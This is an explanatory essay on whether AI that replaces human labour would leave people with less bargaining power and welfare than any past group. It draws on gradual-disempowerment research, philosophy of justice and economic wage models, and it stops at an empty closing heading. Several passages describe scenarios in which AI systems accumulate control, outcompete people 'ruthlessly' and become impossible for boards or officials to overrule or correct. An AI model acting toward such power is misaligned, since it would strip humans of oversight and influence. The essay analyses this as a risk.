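# If Advanced AI No Longer Needs People: Whether Humanity's Position Would Be Worse Than Any in History

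## The claim that people would no longer be needed

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that states, employers and armies have treated ordinary people as well as they have partly because they needed them. A government needs taxpayers and officials, a factory needs workers, and an army needs soldiers who will follow orders. If AI systems could fill all these roles, they argue, the people in charge would lose one of their main reasons to look after everyone else, and humanity would be weaker than any group has ever been.

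The argument is about AI that replaces people, not AI that helps them do their jobs. It usually concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost all the work people do, although physical work would also require robots. Self-sufficient AI would have to meet a higher standard, because the AI systems and machines could maintain, power and reproduce themselves without human work.

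A group is needed, in the sense used here, if others would lose something they value when it stopped working, paying, fighting or obeying. That potential loss gives the group bargaining power, which is what it can obtain because it could refuse to cooperate. How much it can obtain depends on each side's fallback, meaning what each would have without an agreement. For example, a mill owner whose looms run unattended has a good fallback when the weavers walk out.

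### The argument step by step

1. Institutions have served people's interests partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and obey.
2. AI, together with robots, could end that need.
3. The incentive to serve people's interests would then weaken.
4. No earlier group has stood where humanity would stand, because even the harshest rulers of the past still depended on human beings.

A reader could accept that AI will replace most workers and still reject the conclusion, since officials and owners might keep serving people out of conviction or habit, or because the law requires it. Others might agree about the incentives but doubt that machines will ever run a mine or a power grid unattended. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the general point that evidence for one stage of a pathway to catastrophe does not automatically support the other stages.

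*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) observes that past regimes all relied on humans. That may well be true, but a regime can rely on humans without needing every group living under it. A ruler who depends on the farmers and soldiers of one province may have no use for the inhabitants of the next. Humanity's position would therefore look new compared with that of whole populations in the past, but perhaps less so compared with that of the worst-placed groups within them.

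### Less power, least power, worst lives

People who say that humanity would be in its worst position ever can mean at least three things. The most modest is that people would have less bargaining power than before. This follows fairly directly if AI takes over most work, administration and fighting, because a strike or a tax revolt would then do little damage. One visible sign would be a fall in the labour share, the part of national income paid to workers rather than to owners of capital.

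A stronger claim is that people would have less bargaining power than any group in history. Defending it requires identifying the groups whose refusal to cooperate did their rulers the least harm, and showing that humanity's refusal would do even less.

The strongest claim is that people would live worse than any group in history. This is a claim about welfare, which often goes with power but not always. Slave owners needed the people they enslaved and treated them with great cruelty, while many pensioners do no paid work and live comfortably. So if nobody needed people, they could have almost no influence and still live well, as long as whoever held power chose to provide for them. Evidence about bargaining power does not settle how likely that is.

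### A few people in control, or nobody

The argument also covers two different situations. In one, a few people, who might run a company or a government, control the AI and do not need everyone else. Researchers call an AI system aligned when it reliably does what the people it serves want, and this system would be aligned only with its controllers. Some people would still direct events, but most would not.

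In the other situation, AI systems need no one, not even the people who built them or once gave them orders. Nobody could then gain anything by refusing to cooperate, and everyone's welfare would depend on what the systems do. Kulveit and colleagues discuss both the outcome where a few people hold power and the one where power has passed to AI.

It would take much less for a small ruling group to stop needing most people than for AI to stop needing anyone. The group could still rely on some thousands of engineers and technicians, who would keep a bargaining power that everyone else had lost. For AI to need no one, machines would have to dig the ore, make the chips and repair the power stations themselves. The remedies also differ. Spreading ownership of AI widely would directly address the danger from a few controllers, but it would help little against self-sufficient systems unless those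 systems respected human ownership.

### Gradual disempowerment

Disempowerment is the loss of the ability to command resources or influence outcomes. Kulveit and his co-authors gave the name "gradual disempowerment" to a scenario in which people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them, with no coordinated seizure of power by machines or anyone else. They published the paper in January 2025, and Kulveit and colleagues also link to a version at ICML 2025, a large machine-learning conference. Its six core claims appear in plain form in 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by an organisation that advises people on careers:

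1. Large societal systems, such as economies and governments, tend to serve human interests, roughly.
2. Several things keep them doing so, including voting, consumer demand, and the systems' reliance on human labour and thinking.
3. Systems that rely less on people and more on advanced AI will serve human interests less well.
4. AI may outcompete people for key roles partly because it pursues the directions it receives more ruthlessly, and this could pull the systems further from human interests.
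5. Trouble in one system makes trouble in others more likely, as when powerful companies sway a government.
6. People could gradually lose their influence, perhaps permanently, and in the extreme case humanity could die out.

80,000 Hours bases its opening claim only on the overall record, in which the population has grown much larger and people have become richer and live longer. It grants that these systems also produce wars and pollution.

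Kulveit and his co-authors distinguish two ways in which people keep such systems working in their interest. Explicit control is what people do to steer the systems, such as voting for a party or buying one product and not another. Implicit control works without anyone intending it. For example, a state that relies on income tax has a reason to keep its workers healthy and literate whichever party wins the election. The state loses that reason if AI takes over the work. Explicit control may also weaken, because most people get the money they spend from their jobs, and a consumer without income has no say in what companies make.

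The argument has a stronger and a weaker form, which differ on how much people would lose. In the stronger form, given in the paper's executive summary, institutions have stayed aligned with human interests "only because of the necessity of human participation". If that is right, votes and laws have worked because people were needed, and would weaken once people were no longer needed. In the weaker form, given in the six claims, reliance on people is one support among several, and some of the others might hold by themselves. Most of the disagreement about the argument is over which form is right, and only the historical record can help to decide that.

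In the scenario that 80,000 Hours sketches, no one has to act maliciously and no AI has to deceive its users. A financial firm adopts AI trading systems that beat human traders, and politicians use AI advisers to win elections. These early adopters do well, so their competitors follow. Later, a company's board tries to overrule its AI, and the share price collapses because the AI had the better strategy. Officials find that they no longer understand the systems behind key public services well enough to change them. 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain how likely any of this is, and it lists reasons for doubt, including that advanced AI might itself help people deal with the problem.

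The paper distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment in each of the three areas it covers. The Decoder's *Study warns*, a news report on the paper, describes them roughly as follows.

| Area | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People lose economic influence although society as a whole prospers | People struggle to meet basic needs |
| Culture | Human culture may flourish, but at the margins | Culture changes faster than people can understand or affect |
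| States | Government looks efficient while citizens lose influence | The state perpetuates itself and puts its own power before serving people |

The distinction is clearest in the economic row, where disempowerment is relative if people stay comfortable and absolute if they cannot secure basic needs. Kulveit and his co-authors accept that relative disempowerment need not lower anyone's quality of life, so their scenario does not by itself support the claim that people would live worse than any group in history.

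They nevertheless treat a permanent loss of influence as an existential catastrophe, a term for events that destroy humanity's long-term prospects, whether or not anybody dies. Sienicki and Sienicki take a similar view. They define permanent disempowerment as humanity losing both its influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic way of regaining it, which could happen amid material prosperity. They add that handing decisions to AI does not by itself cause this, since people may keep the right to take the decisions back and institutions able to do so. Not everybody accepts that comfort without control would be a catastrophe. 80,000 Hours allows that some versions could look like a utopia, with people flourishing under benevolent AI.

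Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine use the term "intelligence curse" for a related idea, that states and companies would have little incentive to invest in people once their income comes from AI. A government that taxes a handful of AI companies instead of wages gains much less from having educated and productive citizens. Drago and Laine modelled the idea on rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue rather than taxes on their citizens. The intelligence curse is narrower than gradual disempowerment because it concerns the incentives of institutions that people still run, and it best fits a situation in which a few people control the AI.

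### Earlier versions of the idea

In 1863, Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, supposed that people would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. Osborne's *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise* reports that he published his essay on the evolution of machines in a local newspaper under the name "Cellarius" and reused it in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). In the text printed in *A First Year in Canterbury Settlement With Other Early Essays*, Butler expects the machines to "treat us kindly" because their existence will depend on ours. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018) explains that they would still rely on people to feed them, repair them and produce their offspring.

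Butler's argument is the present one with its main premise reversed. He inferred that machines would treat people well because they would need them, but that inference would give no comfort if machines could feed and repair themselves. The reassuring version still has defenders, including Stock (2026) in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*. Stock contends that a future AI would have no need to get rid of humanity because people are so useful to it, but this holds only as long as they stay useful.

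The political theorist Hannah Arendt compared slaves with stateless people in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951). In a passage that appears on For Work / Against Work, a reference site on writing about work, she argues that even a slave had "a place in society", because others needed slaves' labour, and that this kept slaves inside the human community. People whom no political community would protect had lost even that place. Her comparison comes close to the claim that not being needed is worse than any earlier form of subjection. But the superfluous people she wrote about had not lost their place to machines. Totalitarian regimes, according to emptywheel's summary in *The Origins of Totalitarianism Part 7*, claimed to be carrying out laws of nature or of history. A regime with such a programme may destroy people whose work it could use.

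The version of this claim closest to today's debate comes from Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who killed three people in a 17-year bombing campaign. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) quotes at length his passage about machines that can do everything better than people. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, found the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and learned who had written it only when he turned the page. Joy called Kaczynski's murders criminally insane but saw some merit in the passage's reasoning.

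The passage, like the current literature, separates a situation in which the machines make all their own decisions from one in which a tiny elite controls them. Kaczynski expected people to become dependent on the machines gradually, without the machines seizing power. People would hand over one decision after another because the machines decided better, until switching them off "would amount to suicide". If an elite kept control, he wrote, "the masses will be superfluous, a useless burden on the system". A ruthless elite might then kill them, and a humane one might reduce the birth rate until they died out. An elite of "soft-hearted liberals" might keep everyone fed and occupied, but people would be reduced to the status of domestic animals. Butler had used the same image, but his tame humans were safe because the machines depended on them, a protection that Kaczynski's would lack if the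 elite's goodwill ended.

Joy also quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who argued that in a completely free market, robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space and drive prices so high that people could no longer afford to live. This adds competition for the resources people need to the danger of losing their jobs. Moravec thought governments could prevent this, perhaps for a long while, by taxing the robots' output and supporting people "in high style". In the 2010s the historian Yuval Noah Harari described the older worry about jobs with the term "useless class", meaning people whose work no longer has economic value.

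### The argument reaches the general press

The Decoder, which covers the AI industry, reported on the Kulveit paper soon after it appeared. General news outlets were slower to take up the idea. Public debate about AI catastrophe had grown by September 2026, after several AI executives endorsed slowing development for safety reasons. That month the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) covered nuclear war, engineered disease and runaway AI. It quoted the cybersecurity researcher Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, who called such arguments "sci-fi" and said that they help AI companies to recruit. His complaint applies less to gradual disempowerment, which requires only that institutions keep choosing the cheaper or more effective option, without any rogue machine or secret weapon.

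On 19 October, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026) presented gradual disempowerment to a general audience, under a headline suggesting that it "may be the hardest to stop". The article reports that researchers think the time to prepare is now, and one of them calls it "a civilization-scale problem". Its reporter, Shaun Raviv, holds a fellowship from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that pays for news coverage of AI, so the article is weak evidence that newsrooms took up the subject on their own.

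## How being needed gives people bargaining power

The idea that rulers depend on the people they rule is much older than the debate about AI. In the middle of the sixteenth century, Étienne de La Boétie, a French law student who later became a judge, asked in his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* why a million people would serve one man with only two eyes and two hands. He argued that the other eyes that spied on them and the other hands that beat them belonged to the tyrant's own subjects. In Harry Kurz's 1942 translation, La Boétie writes, "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed," concluding that people could bring a tyrant down without attacking him if they stopped serving him.

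He also tried to explain why people so rarely do this. People born under a tyrant take his rule as natural. Roman emperors kept the poor content with games and free meals, which they paid for with what they had taken from the same people. The main reason, in his view, was that many people profit from tyranny. Five or six favourites are close to the tyrant, six hundred others profit under them, and six thousand more run the provinces and the finances, so that perhaps millions gain something from it. La Boétie did not publish the essay in his lifetime, and Liberty Fund's *Étienne de la Boétie, "The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude"* reports that scholars still argue about how much his friend Montaigne influenced it.

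Two centuries later, the Scottish philosopher David Hume described a narrower kind of dependence. In *Of the First Principles of Government*, he wrote that "Force is always on the side of the governed," so rulers have only people's opinions to support them. But he thought a ruler didn't need everyone's good opinion. A sultan of Egypt might drive his unarmed subjects like cattle, as long as he could persuade his mamluks, the slave soldiers who guarded him. Fear alone would not be enough, because one man has little strength of his own and can frighten a country only if others are already willing to act for him. If machines could guard a ruler, he would for the first time not need to persuade anyone.

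### Power as the other side's dependence

In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), the American sociologist Richard Emerson defined A's power over B as equal to B's dependence on A. B's dependence rises with how much B wants what A can provide, and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere. By this definition, a person has power only in relation to someone else.

Emerson illustrated this with two children who have only each other to play with, so they take turns and neither dominates. Then a third child moves in nearby and befriends only the first. The first child now has someone else to play with and slowly starts to get his way, although the second is as good a playmate as before. AI could weaken workers' bargaining power in the same way, even if they remain just as skilled and hard-working.

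Emerson thought that how easily people can be replaced also affects how much others value them. In his view, society has historically ranked physicists above plumbers mainly because physicists are harder to replace, rather than because physics matters more. If he was right, people might lose some of their standing as well as their wages once machines could do their work.

In *You Will Eat The Bugs*, Woodhouse reads Émile Durkheim, a French sociologist of the late nineteenth century, as connecting people's rights to how much others depend on them. A community of self-sufficient farming households could lose a quarter of its members and carry on much as before, but a society of specialists could not. On this reading, that is why societies of specialists hold individual rights almost sacred. Woodhouse gives the example of American airport security staff, a few thousand of whom can disrupt air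 travel nationwide by staying at home. He infers that rights will not survive once people produce nothing of economic value.

The airport example shows that travellers depend on a few thousand staff acting together rather than on each of them. Dividing work into small tasks can even make one person easier to replace, because a newcomer has only one to learn. Interdependence therefore explains the bargaining power of large groups better than it explains why a state would respect a single person's rights. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine apply the argument to the whole population, saying that citizens can remove their leaders because "the leaders cannot have an economy or a military without the people".

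### How much each side gets

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for how two sides would divide the gains from cooperating. In its simplest form, each side gets its fallback plus half of what cooperation adds:

people's share = people's fallback + ½ × (output − people's fallback − ruler's fallback)

Output is what the two sides produce together, and the amount in brackets is what they would lose by failing to agree. Nash's general rule picks the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The gains are split equally when the sides are dividing something like money and each side values every extra unit as much as the last. Real bargains are often less even, because a ruler with full granaries can hold out longer than a hungry population.

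Suppose a ruler and the people together produce 100 units a year. The ruler alone could produce 20, and the people alone could get 4 from their own land, so cooperation adds 76. If the two sides split that gain equally, the people get 38 on top of their 4, or 42 in total.

Now suppose AI raises output to 1,000 but also lets the ruler produce 990 without the people. Cooperation then adds only 6, so the people get 4 plus half of that, or 7. The economy has grown tenfold, but their income has fallen by five-sixths.

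The people get less because AI raises the ruler's fallback, not because it raises output. The same formula can be written as half of output, plus half of the people's fallback, minus half of the ruler's, so the people gain from AI whenever it raises output by more than it raises the ruler's fallback. If AI helped people do their jobs instead of replacing them, and the ruler could produce only 500 without them, they would get 252, six times what they had before.

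The example so far assumes that the ruler leaves the people's land alone. If he could seize it and get the same 4 units from it, his fallback would rise to 994, theirs would drop to zero, and they would get 3 units.

| Situation | Output | Ruler's fallback | People's fallback | Added by cooperation | People get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 20 | 4 | 76 | 42 |
| AI that still needs people | 1,000 | 500 | 4 | 496 | 252 |
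| AI that hardly needs people | 1,000 | 990 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| The same, with the land open to seizure | 1,000 | 994 | 0 | 6 | 3 |

Before AI, the same threat to the land would have cut the people's share only from 42 to 38, because most of their income came from work. Once their work adds little, they live mainly on their fallback, so it matters much more whether someone can take it away. If people need 5 units to survive, an income of 7 is relative disempowerment and an income of 3 is absolute disempowerment. If the ruler could also produce the last 6 units alone, the people would get nothing.

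The people's share also depends on what they might do if the two sides failed to agree. If unrest could cut the ruler's fallback from 990 to 700, for example, the people would get 152 even though their labour was nearly worthless. The ruler would still need their obedience. They would lose this bargaining power only if AI could also protect the ruler's property from them.

### Why one worker can be replaced and all of them cannot

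The formula treats the people as a single bargainer, which they seldom are. If one docker leaves a port that employs a thousand, the port hires another and loses perhaps a day of one man's work, but if all of them leave, the port can't unload any ships. The dockers will therefore get much less by bargaining separately than by bargaining together. Emerson described joint bargaining of this kind as a coalition, in which several weak parties act as one and so deny the stronger party its alternatives. His examples included the organisation of labour and Marx's call to the workers of the world.

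Acting together is hard because those who take no part also benefit. Suppose a successful strike would bring each docker a pay rise worth 10, and striking costs each one 4 in lost wages. If everyone strikes and wins, each gains 6. But one docker among a thousand hardly affects the outcome, so each does better by staying at work and collecting the rise that the others have won. If they all think this way, there is no strike. Even a docker willing to strike may hold back because he doubts that the others will join him, since a man who strikes alone is likely to lose his job.

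La Boétie's advice to stop serving the tyrant has the same difficulty. A million people could ruin him by refusing together, but the first to refuse would face his guards alone. The tyrant can also reward those who stay loyal, as he does through La Boétie's chain of favourites.

Small groups can sometimes solve the problem by withholding help from those who do not contribute. Sugden, in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, describes a practice in some British working-class communities before the welfare state. When a worker fell ill, his workmates held a collection for him. In Sugden's model, a member who refuses to pay when it is his turn loses his own claim to help until he pays again. As long as the group is likely to last, each member does best by paying. Workers can put similar pressure on a colleague who breaks a strike, and some strikes have won large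 concessions.

Better organisation among workers would not solve the problem that AI creates. A union gets its bargaining power by controlling the employer's alternatives to its members, and it would not control the machines that could replace them.

### Whether justice depends on strength

Hume saw that this reasoning might apply to moral duties as well as to incomes. He thought that justice, meaning mainly the rules about property and promises, existed only because it was useful. In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagined rational creatures living among people but so weak in body and mind that they could never make anyone feel their resentment. He wrote that the laws of humanity would require people to treat these creatures gently, but justice would not restrain people, and the creatures could own nothing securely, since "our permission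 is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions." The people in the example are in a similar position once the ruler can take their land.

Hume's creatures might still be useful, since he describes them as giving "servile obedience", but they cannot resist or refuse to serve. The ruler gets their work whether or not they agree, so the work gives them no bargaining power. Being needed therefore protects people only if they can withhold what others need from them.

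Hume said that people stand in this relation to animals. He added that Europeans had been tempted to think they stood in the same relation to American Indians, and had thrown off the restraints of justice "and even of humanity" in treating them. His example gives little reason to expect the strong to act humanely when they have nothing to fear.

Philosophers still disagree about whether justice can be based on mutual advantage, meaning that its rules are the ones that benefit everyone who follows them. David Gauthier held a strict version of this view. According to a summary quoted in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* (Van Schoelandt, 2022), he excluded animals, children, severely disabled people and future generations from the moral agreement because they offer its parties nothing those parties could not get without them. If Gauthier's view is right, people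 whom AI had made useless would have no claim of justice on the AI's owners.

John Rawls rejected this approach. He held that justice is what people could reasonably agree to if they took proper account of everyone's interests, regardless of who is stronger. "To each according to his threat advantage is not a conception of justice," he wrote. On this view, the ruler wrongs the people when he pays them 7 because he no longer needs them, even if the formula accurately predicts that payment.

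Vanderschraaf (2011), in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, argues that a system of mutual advantage need not limit its benefits to those who contribute. In the workmates' collection, for example, suppose the workers also had to pay for members who could never contribute, and anyone who refused lost his own claim to help. Each worker would then have a selfish reason to support people who could give him nothing. Sugden replies that such a practice is not mutually advantageous, and that in Hume's theory it creates duties of humanity rather than of justice. He adds that Hume may have thought duties of humanity just as strict, since Hume considered a father bound to look after his children.

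Vanderschraaf's answer is less reassuring about AI than about disabled people today. It works because the contributors depend on one another, and in the model as Sugden presents it, only a small proportion of the group cannot contribute. If AI replaced nearly everyone, most people would be unable to contribute, and few would have a selfish reason to keep the rule protecting those who can't. Van Schoelandt concedes that, in any case, theories of mutual advantage cannot guarantee protection for the vulnerable, but he thinks a guarantee is too much to ask of a theory of justice.

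Even if Rawls is right about what the strong owe the weak, the strong might not provide it. His view would protect people only if those who controlled the AI, or the AI itself, accepted and acted on it.

### What the model leaves out

The formula assumes that each side cares only about what it gets for itself. Parents do not treat their children this way, and a ruler who cared about his people might give them 200 of his 993 units even if they could not demand it. Moral belief can have the same effect without affection. Hume thought that government rests on opinion, including the beliefs that some people have a right to rule and that others have a right to their property. He observed that people will spend "blood and treasure" to uphold what they think is just. An official who believed in property rights might refuse to seize the people's land, and a ruler who depended on such officials would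 have to leave it alone. If AI did the officials' work, this protection would depend on the beliefs of far fewer people, or on what the AI would refuse to do.

Law and ownership can also raise people's fallback. Suppose the people owned shares in the AI worth 300 units a year and the ruler respected this. Their fallback would be 304 and his would be 690, and under the formula they would get 307 even though their labour added almost nothing. Hume thought people respect property without constant force because everyone does better when possessions are secure, so each person leaves others' possessions alone as long as the others do the same. He thought a large society also needs a government to enforce these rules. Owners with no other power would have to rely on that government.

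Drago and Laine accept that cultures and institutions are strong and do not change as soon as incentives do, but they argue that incentives shape them in the long run. Nearly all farming societies became hierarchical, whatever their people had believed before, and industrial states later found that educated and fairly free citizens made them richer. Competition between states adds to the pressure, because a government that spends heavily on people it does not need may fall behind one that spends less on them. These examples support the view that beliefs tend to follow incentives over generations. They are weaker evidence of how quickly this would happen with AI, or whether people could use the delay to secure their ownership and legal rights.

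## What it would take for an economy to run without people

In the bargaining example, the people lost most of their income because AI let the ruler produce 990 of the economy's 1,000 units without them. Whether AI could do this in a real economy is partly a question about technology, but the answer also depends on what "not needing people" means. An economy could cross any of three thresholds:

1. The price threshold: human work loses most of its price, so most people could earn only a small fraction of today's wages.
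2. The output threshold: total output would not noticeably fall if people stopped working.
3. The self-sufficiency threshold: AI systems and machines could run the mines, power stations and chip factories, and repair whatever broke, with nobody working at all.

An economy need not cross these thresholds in that order. Tap water is very cheap, but a city that lost it would be in trouble within days. Similarly, wages could collapse while the economy still depended on workers as a group. AI might also become self-sufficient while producing far less than people and machines now produce together. It could then survive everyone's death, even though a general strike would still do great damage.

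### Which work growth depends on

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo models an economy that has crossed the output threshold. Restrepo is an economist at Yale University and has sat on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic since May 2025. He assumes that AGI can do every kind of work if it has enough computing, that the supply of computing grows without limit, and that computers can control whatever machines physical work requires.

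He divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work, depending on whether the economy needs more of it to keep growing. Bottleneck work has to expand with the economy, or its price rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, feeding people, moving goods and doing science. Supplementary work can stay at the same level while the rest of the economy grows, without becoming extremely expensive. He suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, design and the work of courts as examples, and says that which work is supplementary will depend partly on what people want in the future.

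Suppose that only people could repair power lines. Computing keeps doubling but the number of repairers does not, so electricity starts to hold everything else back and repair work becomes more and more valuable. At some point it pays to use computing for repairs, even if AI needs a great deal of it to do the job well. The same eventually happens to every other bottleneck. People may go on repairing lines alongside the AI, but an hour of their work now adds only what a certain amount of computing would have added, and no employer will pay more for the hour than that computing costs:

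highest hourly wage = computing needed to replace an hour of work × price of computing

Some supplementary work may stay entirely human because automating it would cost more than it is worth. These workers earn less than it would cost to replace them with computing, or someone would automate their jobs. Fortune (2026) reported Restrepo's argument that most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough. In his paper, he more cautiously calls this an "intriguing possibility", and he sees no prospect of these workers' wages keeping up with the economy.

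In today's economy, people and machines make each other more productive, and many factories with no workers would make nothing. In the model, once AI can do all the bottleneck work, their contributions simply add up. If computing supplies 990 units of output and people supply 10, output falls by only 1% when everyone stops working. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, but that with AGI "we would not be missed".

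The labour share falls for the same reason. If each worker earns at most what the replacement computing would cost, then

labour share ≤ computing equivalent of all human work ÷ (computing equivalent of all human work + actual computing)

The top of the fraction stays roughly fixed while actual computing grows, so the share falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ calculations a second, and that the world's computers might eventually perform 10⁵⁴, which would leave workers with a share too small to measure. But he cites a 2023 estimate of only about 10²¹ for existing computers, equal to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. Matching eight billion brains would take at least 80,000 times as much computing, unless AI can do the same work with much less computing than a brain.

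Wages need not be low in this economy. Restrepo argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, because any group of workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. If that paid better than working alongside AI, workers in a competitive market would already have moved there. So his economy crosses the output threshold but not the price threshold. A general strike would cost the economy exactly what the workers earned, which might be more than it costs now, but the owners of computing could easily wait it out.

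In *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) are much less certain that workers would benefit. They point out that Restrepo compares the AGI economy with one that has no automation, so workers in today's partly automated economy might still lose by the change. They also note that scarce materials such as rare earth minerals could limit growth however much computing there is. This matters for the zone without AI, because its farms and workshops would have to compete with the AI economy for land, metals and energy. Restrepo accepts that his argument about wages fails in that case. He replies that the total of wages and income from land and other scarce resources would still rise, but a higher total would be little help to people who own no land.

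### The comparative-advantage objection

Many economists doubt that AI could make human work worthless, because of the principle of comparative advantage. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him, because his typing frees her to operate. Similarly, AI might be better than people at everything and still have more valuable uses for its computing power than the work people could do. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, suggest reading Restrepo's paper as a formal version of this argument. An AGI might gain something by trading with people even if they were like ants to it.

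The principle is sound, but it implies little about how high wages will be. Suppose the computing that replaces an hour of a translator's work costs 10 cents. A publisher can still gain by hiring the translator for 9 cents an hour, so the job exists, but at 11 cents the publisher will use the computer. Even at 10 cents, the translator earns only a dollar for a ten-hour day. Barnett (2025), writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, argues in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that the principle is consistent with wages too low to buy enough food.

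Even the translator's job is uncertain if dealing with people adds costs. The publisher has to send the text, wait for the translation and check it, and if that costs 15 cents an hour more than using the computer, the publisher will not hire the translator even for free. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, gives the example of chess in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. A person who teams up with a chess computer can draw against another computer only by deferring to their own computer on every move, so the person contributes nothing.

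How bad a wage of 10 cents an hour would be depends on prices. If computing can replace an hour of anyone's work for 10 cents, then translations, legal advice and anything else whose cost is mostly labor will become very cheap. This is why workers can do well in Restrepo's model. But the price of bread also includes the cost of land and energy, which AI may drive up by competing for them.

Scarce computing could keep wages high. Suppose replacing an hour of the translator's work takes 100 units of computing, which cost a tenth of a cent each. If drug companies want so much computing that the price rises to 40 cents a unit, replacing the hour costs $40, and the translator can charge nearly that much. But if better software reduces the computing required to 10 units, the most the translator can charge falls to about $4. Scarcity therefore protects wages only while demand for computing outgrows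 the supply of chips and power by enough to outweigh improvements in software. Restrepo assumes that these improvements eventually run out, which keeps the limit on wages from falling to zero.

### How wages could collapse while people were still needed

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them, and assumes that machines can do harder tasks over time. At first this raises wages, because workers concentrate on the tasks machines can't yet do, where labor is in short supply. As fewer of these tasks remain, workers crowd into them, until an additional worker is worth no more than an additional machine. Investment in more machinery can delay this, so wages depend on how fast investment grows relative to automation.

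The fall can be sudden. In one of their examples, where the economy has ten times as much capital as labour, wages rise quickly until machines can do about 80% of tasks. Wages start to fall when that share reaches about 83%. By the time it reaches 91%, they have dropped by roughly 85% and a worker earns no more than a machine. Someone looking at this economy at the 80% mark could reasonably conclude that automation was good for workers.

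Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. Two of them involve AGI, and their dates come from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 estimate that it might be 5 to 20 years away.

| Scenario | What machines can do | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, but never all of them | Grows about 2% a year | Keep rising |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Growth reaches 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
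| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Takes off sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | A large share quickly, but some tasks never | Grows fast, then more slowly | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

With the values chosen for the simulations, wages fall to a little over a third of their starting level when they collapse. In the two AGI scenarios, they then stay there while output keeps growing. The simulations show how such an economy could behave, but they are not forecasts.

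In both AGI scenarios, the collapse comes before machines can do everything. Every kind of task is essential in the model, so output would fall to zero if people stopped doing the tasks that only they could do. Workers at the time of the collapse would therefore be in the same position as the dockers, and would keep their joint bargaining power until machines could do the last tasks.

Scarce resources hurt workers in this model too. If minerals or other resources in fixed supply account for a tenth of the economy, wages peak after about 10 years even in the business-as-usual scenario. After about 25 years workers are no longer scarce, even though only people can do some tasks. But a society could reserve some jobs for people, such as priest and judge. Korinek and Suh find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing even when machines could do everything.

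### Whether wages could fall below subsistence

Barnett estimates a 1 in 3 chance that within 20 years human wages will fall below subsistence level, the minimum a person needs to live on, and a 2 in 3 chance that this will happen within 100 years. These are personal guesses based on an argument he calls "not airtight".

Barnett treats every working copy of an AGI as an extra worker. If workers multiply while the number of factories and railways barely changes, each additional worker adds less to output and wages fall. This could happen quickly, because the world's supply of computing doubles every few years and nobody could double the American railway network that fast. But AGI would also help to build factories and invent better methods, which Barnett thinks might keep wages steady or rising for many years.

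Barnett's longer-term worry is about land and energy, which investment cannot create. Before the Industrial Revolution, population growth used up the gains from better farming and kept most people close to subsistence. Later, inventions came fast enough to outpace population. He expects this to end, because there must be a physical limit to how productive technology can become. At 1% a year, productivity would grow by a factor of about 10¹²⁹ in 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

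In the past, when wages fell below subsistence, workers starved, and the shortage of workers pushed wages back up. AGI would remove that floor, because employers could keep adding AI workers as long as each one's earnings covered its running costs. If an AI used less energy than a person for the same work, wages could settle at a level no human could live on. AI could also outbid people for the land that grows their food, as Moravec predicted.

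So Barnett and Restrepo disagree mainly about what will be scarce. If only computing and human skill are scarce, workers as a group gain, but if land and energy are scarce, wages could fall below subsistence even as output grows. The later land and energy become scarce, the more time people would have to secure another income. Barnett stresses that people could still live well on dividends, state support or charity.

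### The comparison with horses

In the early 1980s the Nobel-winning economist Wassily Leontief expected people to become less important in production, just as horses had once farmers bought tractors. The United States had roughly 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960.

When railways took over long journeys in the nineteenth century, demand for horses grew because they still had to carry goods to and from the station. It collapsed only when engines could also do the short journeys and the ploughing. People who infer from two centuries of automation that there will always be work for humans could be making the same mistake as someone who inferred from the railway age that there would always be work for horses.

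Tractors nevertheless replaced horses slowly. *Reshaping the Landscape*, a history of the American farm tractor, discusses why farms used both for so long. One likely reason is that farmers who already owned healthy horses had less to gain from replacing them at once. Companies that already have trained staff and equipment may likewise delay replacing them.

People also differ from horses in ways unrelated to their usefulness. Horses owned nothing, so they could not live on rent or dividends when their work lost its value. They could not vote for a pension or strike, and their owners decided how many to breed. The comparison is therefore a reasonable guide to what might happen to the demand for human work, but a poor one to what would happen to people afterwards.

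### How much people would be missed in late 2026

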